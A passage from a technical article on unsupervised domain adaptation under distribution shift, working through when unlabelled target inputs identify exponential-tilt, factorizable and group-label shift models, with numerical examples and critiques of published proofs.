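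log w′(x,1) = θ_0·T(x) + α_0 − ℓ(x)

log w′(x,0) = θ_1·T(x) + α_1 + ℓ(x).

The crossed log weights have the form of a tilt exactly when ℓ(x) is linear in the tilt features, ℓ(x) = a + b·T(x). In the normal example, ℓ(x) = 2x, so subtracting 2x from the straight tilt's log weight for class 0 gives the crossed tilt's log weight for class 1, −x + 0.5.

When ℓ(x) is linear in T(x), the twin is normally the only rival. Multiplying the observable equation by 1 + exp(ℓ(x)) gives

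[q(x)/p(x)] (1 + exp(ℓ(x))) = exp(θ_1·T(x) + α_1 + ℓ(x)) + exp(θ_0·T(x) + α_0).

The analyst knows the left-hand side. If T takes enough different values and the two exponentials on the right have different slopes, the left-hand side determines both exponentials, but not which of them belongs to which class. If the slopes are the same, the label is unrelated to the inputs in the target, and the class shares could take any value.

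Curved log-odds rule out the twin, and the analyst can check for curvature using source data alone, but other tilts may still give the same distribution of target inputs. Suppose η(x) = 1/(2 + exp(x)), so the log-odds are −log(1 + exp(x)), and let T(x) = x. Weighting class 1 by exp(2x) and leaving class 0 alone gives the same distribution of target inputs, after normalisation, as weighting class 0 by exp(x) and leaving class 1 alone. At x = 2, the probability of class 1 is 0.87 under the first tilt and 0.02 under the second. The tilts aren't twins, since these probabilities don't add up to 1.

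This case also shows that linear independence, a condition Gong and colleagues used for a related problem in 2016, does not guarantee a unique tilt. Maity and colleagues observe that their assumption makes the tilted class densities linearly independent for any coefficients. With two classes, that property holds exactly when the source log-odds aren't linear in T(x). It excludes the twin, but the example with η(x) = 1/(2 + exp(x)) has the property and still allows two tilts. Identification requires the stronger condition that the differences between two rival sets of weights cannot cancel when added across the classes.

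### Choi's two propositions

Choi gives one result on each side of this boundary. Both use a regression with two independent inputs, u and v, and an outcome that can be positive or negative. Only v predicts the sign of the outcome. In the source, the log-odds of a positive outcome are −2 + 3v.

In Choi's Proposition 1, the log weight is au + b + cu for positive outcomes and au − b − cu for negative ones, apart from a common constant. The change in log-odds can therefore depend on u but not on v. The target inputs determine a, b and c uniquely. If we fix u and vary v, the two weights stay the same while the source probability of a positive outcome changes, so two values of v give two equations for the two unknown weights. The proof requires only that this probability varies with v. The model excludes the twin, whose log weights would have to contain v.

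Proposition 2 replaces cu with cv, so the change in log-odds depends on v instead of u. The coefficients (a, b, c) and (a, 2 − b, −3 − c) then give the same input distribution. The second set is again the twin of the first, with 2 and −3 being the source log-odds coefficients with their signs reversed. Choi's numerical case compares (1, 1.2, 0) with (1, 0.8, −3). At v = 1, the target probability of a positive outcome is 0.97 under the first set and 0.03 under the second. At v = −1, the probabilities are 0.07 and 0.93.

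The coefficients (1, 1.2, 0) also belong to the family in Proposition 1, where they are identified. The data are the same in both cases, and the difference comes entirely from what the analyst has ruled out. Choi points out that a good match to the target inputs can't confirm that it was right to leave out the interaction with v.

### What decides between twins in practice

Unlabelled inputs fail to determine the tilt in the image experiments of Maity and colleagues. Their source classifier for Waterbirds was a logistic regression on T, the same features the tilt uses, so its log-odds are linear in T. They remain linear after temperature scaling, with or without class adjustments.

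As a result, the part of ExTRA's objective that depends on the target inputs has exactly the same value for every solution and its twin. The normaliser N can distinguish them because it uses actual source labels, but only through sampling noise and errors in the source classifier, which carry no information about the target labels. With more than two classes, every relabelling of a solution leaves the target-dependent part of the objective unchanged. The BREEDS experiment used the same kind of classifier, and its 30 classes can be relabelled in 30!, or about 2.7 × 10³², ways.

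A more flexible source classifier could reveal curved log-odds and so exclude the twin, but identification would then depend on estimating that curvature accurately. Another remedy is to use fewer features for the tilt than for the classifier. Tasche notes that every exponential tilt is a sparse joint shift, a model proposed by Chen and colleagues in which the remaining features keep the same distribution given the label and the shifted features. These remaining features can separate the classes, but there are none when T contains every feature.

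The Waterbirds runs used no penalty, so which of the twin solutions the search approached depended on its starting point and length. A reversed solution would tend to rank the models backwards, but ExTRA's average rank correlations were positive for all five targets, so the search seems usually to have ended nearer the right solution than the reversed one.

Where there is a penalty, it is possible to work out which solution it prefers. Let a + b·T(x) be the source log-odds and a_Q + b_Q·T(x) the target log-odds under some solution. Expanding the squares shows that the twin's sum of squared coefficients is larger than that solution's by

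2(a a_Q + b·b_Q).

An L2 penalty therefore selects the solution whose target coefficients point in broadly the same direction as the source coefficients. This is sensible if the relation between features and label has changed only moderately. But the penalty selects the wrong solution if a spurious correlation has reversed and dominates the other features, which is when the correction matters most.

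The simulation with two round clouds, in which the horizontal coordinate's relation to the class reverses between source and target, illustrates both outcomes. The source coefficients are (−2δ, −4) and the true target coefficients are (2δ, −4), so their dot product, 16 − 4δ², is positive when δ is below 2 and negative when it is above 2. A search that starts from no tilt would tend to find the solution that the penalty favours, because that solution is closer to the start. This fits the finding that the tilt with both coordinates helped only when δ was small.

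Choi writes that a penalty can select one solution but cannot supply the missing information. Hard limits on the coefficients, however, exclude some solutions. In a simulation with three normally distributed classes, Choi allowed slopes only between −1.5 and 1.5. Every exchange of labels would have needed a slope outside that range, so the limits identified the tilt. Setting these limits amounts to assuming that no class moves by more than 1.5 standard deviations in either coordinate. That was true in the simulation, but an analyst with real data would have to justify it without target labels.

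### Anchor sets

An anchor set for class k is a region of inputs where only class k occurs in the source. Maity and colleagues prove that the target inputs determine all the coefficients if every class has an anchor set and the tilt features vary enough within each one.

The proof takes a few lines. At an input x in the anchor set for class k, η_k(x) = 1 and all other source probabilities are 0. The observable equation reduces to q(x)/p(x) = w(x,k), so the data reveal this weight directly. Taking logs gives

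θ_k·T(x) + α_k = log(q(x)/p(x)).

This is a linear equation in the p + 1 unknowns θ_k and α_k. Enough different values of T(x) determine them, and the tilt formula then gives the weight of class k everywhere else, including where the classes overlap.

The published proof uses p inputs whose tilt features are linearly independent, which is one too few. With a single tilt feature, one input gives one equation for two unknowns, a slope and an intercept. If T(x) = 2 and the log ratio is 1, a slope of 0.5 with intercept 0 and a slope of 0 with intercept 1 both fit. Each anchor set needs p + 1 affinely independent values of T, meaning values that don't all lie in an affine subspace of dimension less than p. The theorem is correct if "p-dimensional" in its statement means that each anchor set contains such values.

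The theorem assumes an anchor set for every class, but anchor sets for all but one are enough, as long as the tilt features also vary enough in the remaining class. Suppose there are two classes and only class 1 has an anchor set. Once its coefficients are known, subtracting w(x,1)η(x) from the input ratio leaves w(x,0)(1 − η(x)), which determines the weight of class 0 wherever that class occurs. In medicine, a finding that occurs only in patients with the disease could serve as the anchor, even if no finding rules the disease out.

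The requirement that T vary within an anchor set is demanding. If T indicates only whether the background is grass or sand, an anchor set for cows must include unmistakable cows on both. If T consists of the 512 Waterbirds features, the features of unmistakable waterbirds would have to vary in all 512 directions.

### Are anchor sets realistic?

Assuming that anchor sets exist is weaker than some earlier assumptions. Maity and colleagues contrast it with the assumption of Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2020) that each class occupies its own region of inputs in both populations. Every input would then be an anchor, and a classifier could be perfect in both populations, leaving no misleading proportions to correct. The anchor set assumption allows classes to overlap outside the anchor sets, but Cheng and colleagues still count it among the strong assumptions in this field.

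Anchor sets also conflict with the rest of Maity and colleagues' method. A logistic regression never gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so if the logistic model of the source is correct, no anchor set exists. The convergence theorem for ExTRA requires the classifier's log-probabilities to converge to the true ones, but in an anchor set the true log-probability of every other class is minus infinity. As written, the theorem that identifies the coefficients and the theorem that gives their rate of convergence can't both apply to the same population.

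The condition concerns only the source, so labelled source data can show that it fails but can't confirm that it holds. Even if all 300 source examples in some region belong to class 1, up to about 1% of the source population there could belong to class 0, at 95% confidence. Such a small exception is harmless only if its weight is moderate. At x = 3 in the normal example, 99.75% of the source belongs to class 1. Treating this point as an anchor would give w(3,1) ≈ 7.45, which is close to the truth under the straight tilt. Under the crossed tilt, the 0.25% of the source in class 0 has a weight of 2,981 and accounts for nearly all the target inputs there.

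Such near-anchors become informative when the weights are bounded. If no weight exceeds 100, then w(3,1) must lie between 7.22 and 7.47, which rules out the crossed tilt. Subpopulation shift implies such a bound, because mixing the same groups in new proportions can't raise any weight above 1 divided by the smallest group's source share. In Waterbirds that share is 1.2%, so the bound is about 86. Where the source probability of landbird is 0.999, the twin would give waterbirds 999 times the true weight of landbirds, which would exceed the bound unless such landbirds were rare in the target. Near-anchors are therefore informative only in regions that the target also covers.

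Maity and colleagues argue that the anchor assumption is mild and that only extreme data violate it. Their evidence is the simulation with the two clouds, which can't support the claim as stated. Normal densities are never zero, so the simulation has no anchor set for any δ. When both coordinates are tilt features, the twin fits perfectly for every δ. When only the horizontal coordinate is used, the twin is outside the family, and the method worked even at large δ without anchors.

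δ does affect how close the target inputs come to being anchors. At the centre of the target's class 1 cloud, the source log-odds of class 1 are 8 − 2δ². The corresponding probability is 0.998 when δ = 1 and 0.5 when δ = 2, the two cases that Maity and colleagues plot. The simulation is good evidence that near-anchors can steer a fit towards the right solution, but it provides little evidence of how common they are in real data.

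### Factorizable joint shift

Instead of adding a condition on the source, an analyst could choose a simpler model of the shift. He, Yang and Wang proposed factorizable joint shift in 2021, in which the weight is a product of one factor for the input and one for the label:

w(x,y) = u(x) v(y).

A constant v gives covariate shift, and a constant u gives label shift. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) describes the general case as a sequence of the two. The model is attractive because the analyst would not have to choose between them in advance.

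Tasche shows that the target inputs don't identify it. The reason is simple for a binary label. Choose any positive number c and set

w(x,0) = [q(x)/p(x)] / (1 − η(x) + cη(x)) and w(x,1) = c w(x,0).

These weights factorize and satisfy the observable equation for every c, so the data do not determine c. At every input, the target odds of class 1 are c times the source odds. In the sequence, the label-shift step can have any size because the covariate-shift step can then adjust the input distribution to match the observed one.

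The table applies this to the earlier hospital example, in which the classifier flags 45% of target patients.

| c | Sick among flagged | Sick among unflagged | Target prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 33% | 1% | 16% |
| 1 (covariate shift) | 67% | 5% | 33% |
| 4 (label shift) | 89% | 18% | 50% |
| 16 | 97% | 47% | 70% |

Tasche proves that any prevalence strictly between 0 and 1 is possible when η(x) is never 0 or 1. Anchor sets wouldn't help to find c. At an anchor for class 1, the weight w(x,1) equals q(x)/p(x) whatever c is, and since u(x) can be any function, its value there doesn't constrain its values at other inputs. In an exponential tilt, by contrast, coefficients learned at the anchors apply everywhere.

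He, Yang and Wang also proposed a method for fitting their model without target labels. They report that it tended to return covariate shift, and that they divided the inputs into discrete cells to prevent this. Tasche suspects that the method's objective implicitly assumed covariate shift.

Additional information can determine c. If the analyst knows the target prevalence from an outside source, such as official statistics, c is unique as long as the features carry some information about the label. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) instead requires that multiplying any class's source density by the input factor give another probability density. If the class densities are linearly independent, this requirement identifies the target distribution. In the hospital example, it leaves only c = 4. Choi's model with c = 0 in Proposition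 1 is also factorizable, and it is identified because its input factor may depend only on u.

Even with c known, a factorizable shift would be the wrong model for the four-cell example. It multiplies the odds of a cow by the same number at every input, but the true odds fall on grass and rise on sand. An exponential tilt on the background allows the odds to change differently on each background. It also excludes the twin, because the source log-odds depend on the measurement in Z as well as on the background. Cheng and colleagues restrict their tilt to recorded attributes such as the background, and describe the resulting conditions as much milder and easier to verify than anchor sets.

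## What does group-label shift add, and when does it identify the target relation?

An exponential tilt on every feature can reproduce the target inputs with the labels swapped. Cheng and colleagues exclude that solution by letting the weights depend on the recorded attribute A but not on the remaining features Z. The restriction follows from group-label shift, the assumption that Z has the same distribution in both populations among examples with the same attribute and the same label:

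Q(Z | A, Y) = P(Z | A, Y).

In the cows and camels example, the animals in each of the four cells, such as cows on grass, must have the same range of measurements in the source and the target. The number of pictures in each cell can change freely, as long as every cell that occurs in the target also occurs in the source.

### One weight for each cell

Splitting each density into two factors shows how the assumption simplifies the weights:

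w(x,y) = [q(a,y) q(z|a,y)] / [p(a,y) p(z|a,y)] = q(a,y)/p(a,y).

The factors for Z cancel, so every cow on grass gets the same weight, whatever its measurement. We write w_1(a) and w_0(a) for the weights of labels 1 and 0 when A = a. With cows as label 1, w_1 is 0.25 on grass and 3 on sand, and w_0 is 5 on grass and 0.25 on sand.

*Sparse Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (Tasche, 2023) also proves the converse, that group-label shift holds if the weight depends only on A and Y. If q(a,z,y) = w_y(a) p(a,z,y), then summing over z gives q(a,y) = w_y(a) p(a,y), and dividing the first equation by the second gives q(z|a,y) = p(z|a,y). Anyone who reweights a data set with one number per (a,y) cell is therefore assuming group-label shift.

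The weights change the source log-odds by an amount that depends only on the attribute:

log-odds in target = log-odds in source + log w_1(a) − log w_0(a).

On grass this divides the odds of "cow" by 20, and on sand it multiplies them by 12. The association between background and animal can therefore weaken, disappear or reverse. But within one background, the order of the pictures from least to most cow-like stays the same, so a good source classifier already ranks the grass pictures correctly for the target and only needs a different cut-off.

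The weight can also be written as

w_y(a) = [q(a)/p(a)] · [Q(y|a)/P(y|a)].

The first factor is the change in the group's size, which the analyst can observe because both data sets record A. The second is an ordinary label-shift weight for that group. Group-label shift is therefore a separate label shift within each group, combined with any change in group sizes.

### Which shifts it includes

Label shift is the special case in which neither w_1 nor w_0 varies across groups. Group-label shift also includes covariate shift confined to A, in which the groups change size but the distribution of Y and Z within each group stays the same. In that case, w_1 and w_0 are equal within each group. For example, the target might contain more grass pictures, but 80% of them would still show cows.

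Cheng and colleagues' framework doesn't include covariate shift in general, although they describe it as subsuming both covariate shift and label shift. Suppose that photographers in the target prefer ambiguous animals, so measurements near 3.3 become more common on grass, and that η(x) stays the same. This is covariate shift, but the weight q(x)/p(x) varies with the measurement, which can't happen under group-label shift. Tasche shows that such a counterexample exists whenever Z helps to predict the label beyond what A reveals and η(x) is never 0 or 1. When η(x) is never 0 or 1, covariate shift and group-label shift can hold together only if q(x)/p(x) depends on A alone.

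Chen and colleagues published the same equation in 2022 under the name sparse joint shift, although Cheng and colleagues call the group-label shift assumption novel. In Chen and colleagues' version, the label and at most m features shift together. They claimed only that it covers label shift and the form of covariate shift confined to those features.

Chen and colleagues have to discover which features shifted, whereas Cheng and colleagues take the set of shifted features, A, as given, which makes identification easier. Chen and colleagues need the classes to be distinguishable from the features left after removing both the true set and any rival set of up to m features. If m is more than half the number of features, the two sets together can include every feature, leaving none to distinguish the classes. When A is known, the analyst only has to consider the features outside it.

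Choosing how many features to include in A involves a trade-off. Tasche proves that if the assumption holds for one set of features, it also holds for every larger set, so moving a doubtful feature from Z to A makes the assumption safer. If A contains every feature, every shift with overlap satisfies the assumption. But the analyst needs something in Z that distinguishes the classes. In the four-cell simulation, moving the measurement into A would leave Z with three coordinates that carry no further information about the animal, so the weights would no longer be identifiable.

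### When the assumption is plausible

Group-label shift suits cases in which an outcome becomes more common in some groups than in others but looks the same when it occurs. Chen and colleagues simulated this with COVID-19 test records. In the source, 40% of both young and old people tested positive, while in the target the rate was 50% among the young and 80% among the old, as might happen with a variant more harmful to old people. The age distribution stayed the same, so the weights for old people are 0.8/0.4 = 2 for those who test positive and 0.2/0.6 = 1/3 for those who test negative. For young people, the weights are 1.25 for positive tests and 0.83 for negative tests.

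A real variant might also change the symptoms of infected people, and then the assumption would fail. A change in the equipment that records symptoms would also violate it. So would longer delays before patients at a rural clinic seek help, because sick patients would then arrive with more advanced disease than sick patients of the same age in the city.

Groups that are too broad can hide a change of this kind. Cheng and colleagues suggest dividing patients into minors, adults and seniors, and the assumption allows symptoms to differ between these groups. But suppose a blood marker is abnormal, at both the city hospital and the clinic, in 60% of sick patients aged 65 to 79 and 90% of those aged 80 or over. If the hospital's sick seniors are divided evenly between the two age ranges, 75% have an abnormal marker. If four fifths of the clinic's sick seniors are 80 or over, 84% do. The distribution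 of Z given "senior" and "sick" differs between the two sites, although it is the same within each age range. Splitting seniors into these two age ranges would restore the assumption.

Selection by symptoms is another common problem. If a clinic sends only patients with a cough for an X-ray, coughing is more common in its data than among patients elsewhere of the same age and disease status. Covariate shift may be a better model here, because selecting patients by their recorded features doesn't change the probability of disease given those features.

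Waterbirds satisfies the assumption almost by construction, since its creators chose the background for each bird and could change the pairings without changing the birds. Cheng and colleagues use the background as A and the 512 image features as Z. Unlike ExTRA, their method needs a background label for every target picture.

### How two inputs determine two weights

Identification does not require an exponential tilt. Under group-label shift, the equation that links the weights to the observable input ratio becomes

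q(x)/p(x) = w_0(a) (1 − η(x)) + w_1(a) η(x).

If we fix the attribute and vary Z, η(x) changes but the two weights stay the same. The points for one group therefore lie on a straight line when we plot the input ratio against η, with height w_0(a) at η = 0 and w_1(a) at η = 1. Any two points determine the line, and therefore both weights.

In the four-cell example, grass pictures with a measurement of about 0.4 have η = 0.9, and those with a measurement of about 2.8 have η = 0.6. The analyst would find that the first kind is 0.725 times as common in the target as in the source, and the second kind 2.15 times as common. This gives

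0.1 w_0 + 0.9 w_1 = 0.725

0.4 w_0 + 0.6 w_1 = 2.15.

Multiplying the first equation by 4 and subtracting the second gives 3 w_1 = 0.75, so w_1 = 0.25 and w_0 = 5. These are the true weights for cows and camels on grass, and the analyst has found them without any target labels. Pictures that look more like camels have become more common, and under group-label shift this can only happen if camels have become more common on grass.

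The target relation follows from the weights. The target probability of a cow is the cow term divided by the input ratio, w_1(a) η(x) / [q(x)/p(x)]. The probability of a cow falls from 0.9 in the source to 0.225/0.725 = 0.31 in the target for the first picture, and from 0.6 to 0.15/2.15 = 0.07 for the second.

This method fails if Z carries no information about the animal. Then η is 0.8 for every grass picture, and every picture gives the same equation, 0.2 w_0 + 0.8 w_1 = 1.2. The true weights, w_0 = 5 and w_1 = 0.25, satisfy it, but so do w_0 = w_1 = 1.2 and any other pair with w_1 between 0 and 1.5 and w_0 = 6 − 4w_1. The share of cows among the target's grass pictures could therefore be anything from 0% to 100%.

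An anchor set would reveal one end of the line directly. Group-label shift lets the analyst work out both ends from points between them, so no picture has to be unambiguous.

Without a further model, η must vary within every group to identify the weights, because variation on grass does not help determine the weights on sand. Tasche derives a general version of this condition and shows that, for a binary label, it depends on whether the variance of η within the group is positive. His lemma requires positive variance only in some groups, but his theorem requires it in all of them. With K classes, each group has K unknown weights, so the analyst needs at least K inputs in each group with linearly independent vectors of class probabilities.

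Tasche also points out that the confusion-matrix method for label shift can be applied within each group. Suppose a classifier predicts "cow" whenever the measurement is below 1.5. On either background, it flags 77.3% of cows and 22.7% of camels. In the target, it flags 31.8% of the grass pictures and 63.7% of the sand pictures. The adjusted count gives an estimated share of cows of (0.318 − 0.227)/(0.773 − 0.227) = 0.167 on grass and, by the same formula, 0.75 on sand. Since 60% of the target pictures show grass, the estimated overall share of cows is 0.6 × 0.167 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.40, which is correct. For the same target, the estimates were 0.56 under covariate shift and 0.67 under label shift when the analyst had recorded only the background.

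### Proposition 1

Estimating separate weights for every group becomes impractical when A has many values, such as age in years. Cheng and colleagues therefore add an exponential tilt on A:

log w_y(a) = α_y + β_y·a.

If A consists of d numbers, each class has one intercept and d slopes, which makes 2(d + 1) unknown coefficients in total. Their Proposition 1 establishes that the source distribution of (X, Y) and the target distribution of X determine all of these coefficients under two conditions:

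- **C1.** The source posterior η(x) lies strictly between 0 and 1 at every input.
- **C2.** There are d + 1 values of A, written t_1, …, t_{d+1}, such that (a) η(t_k, z) varies with z at each of them, and (b) the matrix whose columns are (1, t_k) has full rank.

Part (b) requires the chosen values to be affinely independent. Any two different values are enough for a single number such as age, and any three points that aren't on one line are enough for two numbers.

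The proof has two steps. First, suppose that two sets of weights give the same input ratio. Subtracting one equation from the other at A = t_k gives

[w_0(t_k) − w_0\*(t_k)] (1 − η) + [w_1(t_k) − w_1\*(t_k)] η = 0,

where the asterisk marks the second set. By C2(a), this holds for two different values of η. A line that is zero at two points is zero everywhere, so both differences in brackets are zero and the two sets of weights agree at t_k. Second, taking logs gives d + 1 linear equations for each class,

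α_y + β_y·t_k = log w_y(t_k),

and by C2(b) they have exactly one solution.

The same argument excludes the twin, the solution that swaps the labels. The twin's weight for a cow on grass is w_0(a)(1 − η)/η, which is 5 × 0.1/0.9 = 0.56 for the picture with η = 0.9 and 5 × 0.4/0.6 = 3.33 for the picture with η = 0.6. Group-label shift requires one weight for all cows on grass, so the twin violates it. The Waterbirds tilt on all 512 features did not have this requirement, so the argument does not exclude the twin there.

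C1 is unnecessary. Cheng and colleagues use it because their proof divides by 1 − η, but the argument above never divides by η or 1 − η. C1 also forbids the anchor sets that Maity and coauthors required, so as written the two sets of conditions can never both hold. This affects Cheng and colleagues' claim that their conditions are much milder. Without C1, anchors are allowed, and each is a point at the end of a line.

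C2 is a weaker condition on the source than anchor sets, since η only has to vary and doesn't have to reach 0 or 1. But the anchor-set theorem allows every feature to enter the tilt, whereas Proposition 1 depends on Z being excluded from it. Cheng and colleagues have replaced a demanding condition on the source with a stronger assumption about the shift, which is a good trade when the analyst knows which attribute is responsible for the shift and a risky one otherwise.

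### What the exponential form restricts

With a binary attribute, the exponential form can represent any positive weights, because the model has four coefficients for four weights. In the cows and camels example, with grass coded as 0 and sand as 1, the coefficients for camels are α_0 = log 5 ≈ 1.61 and β_0 = log(0.25/5) ≈ −3.00. For cows they are α_1 = log 0.25 ≈ −1.39 and β_1 = log(3/0.25) ≈ 2.48.

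With a binary label and two binary attributes, such as sex and an age band, there are eight cells but only six coefficients. The model therefore assumes that moving from young to old multiplies the weight of a sick patient by the same factor for men as for women. Adding the product of the two attributes as a third tilt feature removes this restriction.

The restriction is greater for a numerical attribute. Suppose the weight of sick patients is 1.5 at age 40 and 3 at age 60. A tilt that is linear in age then implies a weight of 6 at age 80. If the true weight levels off at 3, the model overestimates the number of sick 80-year-olds by a factor of two. If symptoms are uninformative at age 80, the data for that age alone can't determine the weights, so the extrapolation is useful but the analyst can't check it. If symptoms are informative at 80, the weights for that age can be identified separately,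 and comparing them with the linear tilt can reveal the error.

### The parallel with missing data

Statisticians have studied almost the same problem in surveys. Pool the source and target examples, and let R = 1 if an example's label is observed and R = 0 if it is missing. Source examples then have R = 1 and target examples R = 0. If the pool has ρ target examples for every source example, Bayes' rule gives

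P(R=1 | x,y) = 1/(1 + ρ w(x,y)).

So assuming something about the weights also means assuming something about which labels are missing. With equal sample sizes, a camel on grass has a 1/6 (about 17%) chance of having a label, and a cow on grass has a 1/1.25 (80%) chance.

| Shift between source and target | What determines whether the label is observed |
|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The features X, but not the label |
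| Label shift | The label Y, but not the features |
| Group-label shift | The label Y and the attribute A, but not Z |

Covariate shift corresponds to what statisticians call "missing at random". The other two rows are cases of nonignorable missingness, in which the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Handling Nonignorable Missing Data* (Zhao, 2025) gives the example of overweight people who conceal their weight.

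In this literature, Z is called a nonresponse instrument or a shadow variable. Wang, Shao and Kim (2014), in *An Instrumental Variable Approach for Identification and Estimation with Nonignorable Nonresponse*, define a nonresponse instrument as a variable that is related to the outcome but not to the probability of a response once the outcome is known. In practice, as in Zhao's review, researchers also hold other recorded covariates fixed, which correspond to A. Slides from the US National Institute of Statistical Sciences (NISS, 2015) give the example of a study of children's mental health in which the outcome is a teacher's assessment, which is sometimes missing, and Z is a parent's assessment. The parent's assessment helps predict the teacher's, but it may have no further effect on whether the teacher responds once the teacher's assessment is known.

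A nonresponse instrument must be related to the outcome and must not affect whether the outcome is observed. The name can be misleading because the more familiar kind of instrument affects whether the outcome is observed but has no direct relation to the outcome.

The two fields reached similar conclusions about identification. Wang and colleagues proved that without an instrument, the parameters may be unidentifiable even when both the outcome and the response probability follow parametric models. This matches the failure of a tilt that includes every feature. With an instrument, they also require certain likelihood ratios to be monotone in the outcome, which always holds for a binary label because it has only two values. The remaining requirement is that the instrument changes the distribution of the label at fixed values of the other covariates, which is C2(a).

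However, their model of the response probability is narrower than the tilt. As Zhao presents it, the probability is a known function of α + βU + γY, where U denotes the covariates other than the instrument. If that function is logistic, the log-odds of the label change by the same amount in every group, as in Kim and Yu's model. Cheng and colleagues let the change differ between groups by giving each class its own slope.

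Maity objects that researchers have to know the instrument in advance and can't verify its defining property from the observed data. His own method needs no instrument, but replaces it with a condition on the source posterior. Rearranging the equation for two rival sets of weights gives

η(x)/(1 − η(x)) = [w_0\*(x) − w_0(x)] / [w_1(x) − w_1\*(x)].

Maity assumes that no pair of different tilts can produce the source odds in this way. An analyst can check this in principle, because the source data determine η(x). Under group-label shift the check is easy, because the right-hand side depends only on A and so can't equal source odds that vary with Z. Maity's condition lets the tilt depend on all the features, but the analyst still has to assume that the chosen tilt describes the shift correctly, which the source data can't confirm.

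### How much an analyst can verify

Cheng and colleagues call their identification condition "easily verifiable", which is fair for C2. An analyst can fit η to the labelled source data and check on held-out examples whether Z improves predictions within each group. In Waterbirds, this means checking whether image features help tell waterbirds from landbirds on a given background.

But C2 is enough only if group-label shift holds, and the equation that defines group-label shift involves Q(Z | A, Y), which nobody can observe without target labels. The missing-data paper *Verifiable identification condition for nonignorable nonresponse data with categorical instrumental variables* (2023) uses "verifiable" in a similarly limited way. It describes the model for the observed outcomes as testable but assumes the instrument's defining property.

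Group-label shift has some testable consequences. Within each group, the input ratio must be a linear function of η, with nonnegative weights at η = 0 and η = 1. To check this, an analyst can sort the grass pictures into bands by their value of η, divide each band's share of the target by its share of the source, and plot the results against η. In the four-cell example, the line through the points at η = 0.9 and η = 0.6 gives a ratio of 1.44 at η = 0.75. A ratio of 2.5 there would contradict the assumption, unless sampling error or a badly calibrated classifier caused the difference. If η takes only two values in a group, a line always fits, and the analyst can check only the signs of the weights.

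Missing-data methods offer a similar check. Zhao describes how Wang and colleagues estimate the response probability. They weight each observed case by the inverse of that probability and require the weighted averages of the covariates and the instrument to match those of the whole sample. If the instrument has several components, there are more equations than unknown coefficients, and it may be impossible to satisfy them all.

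The assumption also implies that two grass pictures with the same η have the same input ratio. Suppose the target pictures are darker and, on a given background, brightness is unrelated to both the animal and its measurement. Dark and bright pictures with the same η would then have different ratios, so the data would contradict the assumption. This violation doesn't change the target probabilities, because the same factor multiplies both weights. Leaving brightness out of Z restores the assumption.

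A more serious violation can pass every test. Suppose half of the old patients at a clinic are sick, but a fifth of the sick ones have a mild form of the disease, with the same symptoms as healthy patients. The inputs have the same distribution as if 40% of the old patients were sick, all with the usual symptoms. The input ratio is therefore linear in η, and the analyst concludes that the prevalence is 40% instead of 50%.

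Covariate shift can also produce the same target inputs as group-label shift, since it is compatible with any target inputs. The target probabilities of a cow in the two grass pictures would then stay at 0.9 and 0.6, rather than falling to 0.31 and 0.07 as they do under group-label shift.

Even an input ratio that is the same for every z within each group does not identify the target relation. Tasche shows that if η varies within each group, such a constant ratio means that covariate shift and group-label shift either both hold or both fail. If they hold, the target relation equals η(x). But Tasche also gives an example with a constant ratio in which the target probability is η(x)², so an input with a source probability of 0.6 has a target probability of 0.36.

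The choice of A therefore has to depend mainly on knowledge of how the two populations arose. Chen and Shao (2025), in *Instrument, Variable and Model Selection with Nonignorable Nonresponse*, note that existing methods take the instrument as given, although researchers often don't have one. They propose a way to search for one among the covariates, but it requires a parametric model for the outcome given the covariates. In transfer learning, this would mean assuming a parametric model for the label given the features in the pooled population, with no labeled target examples to test it against.

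## Should the estimated weights retrain the classifier or correct its predictions?

Under group-label shift, an analyst only has to estimate one weight for each combination of group and label. The analyst can then either retrain, by fitting a new classifier to the source data with each example weighted by its group and label, or keep the source classifier and use the weights to correct its probabilities. Both methods give the same predictions if the model is correct and there is plenty of data. When Cheng and colleagues compared them using the same estimated weights, the results were almost identical in a simulation but less similar on Waterbirds.

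### Fitting the tilt in two steps

Cheng and colleagues first fit η(x) by logistic regression on the labelled source data. Then they pool the source and target inputs and model which population each input came from. Write r(x) for the input ratio, which is still w_0(a)(1 − η(x)) + w_1(a) η(x), with the tilt supplying the two weights. An input x in the pool then comes from the target with probability

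n_Q r(x) / (n_P + n_Q r(x)).

The second step holds the fitted η fixed and chooses the tilt coefficients that make the observed memberships most likely. Apart from a constant, the log-likelihood is

Σ_target log r(x_j) − Σ_all log(n_P + n_Q r(x_i)).

This is a source-versus-target classifier like the one used for covariate shift, except that its only free parameters are the tilt coefficients. With the true coefficients of the four-cell example, r is 0.725 for grass pictures with η = 0.9 and 2.15 for those with η = 0.6. If the source and target samples are the same size, 42% of the first group and 68% of the second should come from the target. Fitting the model means finding coefficients that reproduce these shares. It needs no separate normaliser like ExTRA's, because at the maximum the predicted probabilities of target membership add up to n_Q.

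Cheng and colleagues justify the first step by saying that unlabelled target data provide no information about η. That is too strong under their own model, because r(x) depends on η, so the memberships carry some information about it. A joint fit would use that information. The two-step fit ignores it, which prevents a wrong tilt model from distorting η.

Maity tried the same membership likelihood and found that it generally gave worse estimates than matching the target inputs under an explicit normalisation constraint. In his simulations, he let the tilt depend on every feature and used a random forest for η, so the ranking may not hold when the tilt depends on only one recorded attribute.

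### Correcting the probabilities

Posterior correction multiplies each class's source probability by that class's weight, then rescales the products to sum to 1. For a binary label, this adds (α_1 − α_0) + (β_1 − β_0)·a to the source log-odds. If a classifier uses only the background, correction changes its odds of a cow from 4 to 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 on grass and from 0.25 to 0.25 × 12 = 3 on sand. These corrected odds equal the target odds.

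For label shift, this is the formula that Saerens and colleagues published in 2002, as Choi notes. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, apply it separately within each demographic group, under the same invariance assumption that Cheng and colleagues make. They recommend calibrating the source model first, because the correction may not change an overconfident model's predictions enough. For example, for a grass picture with η = 0.9, correction should lower the probability of a cow to 0.31. A network whose log-odds are all twice as large as they should be starts at 4.4 instead of 2.2. Correction subtracts 3.0, which leaves log-odds of 1.4, a probability of 0.80, so the network still predicts "cow".

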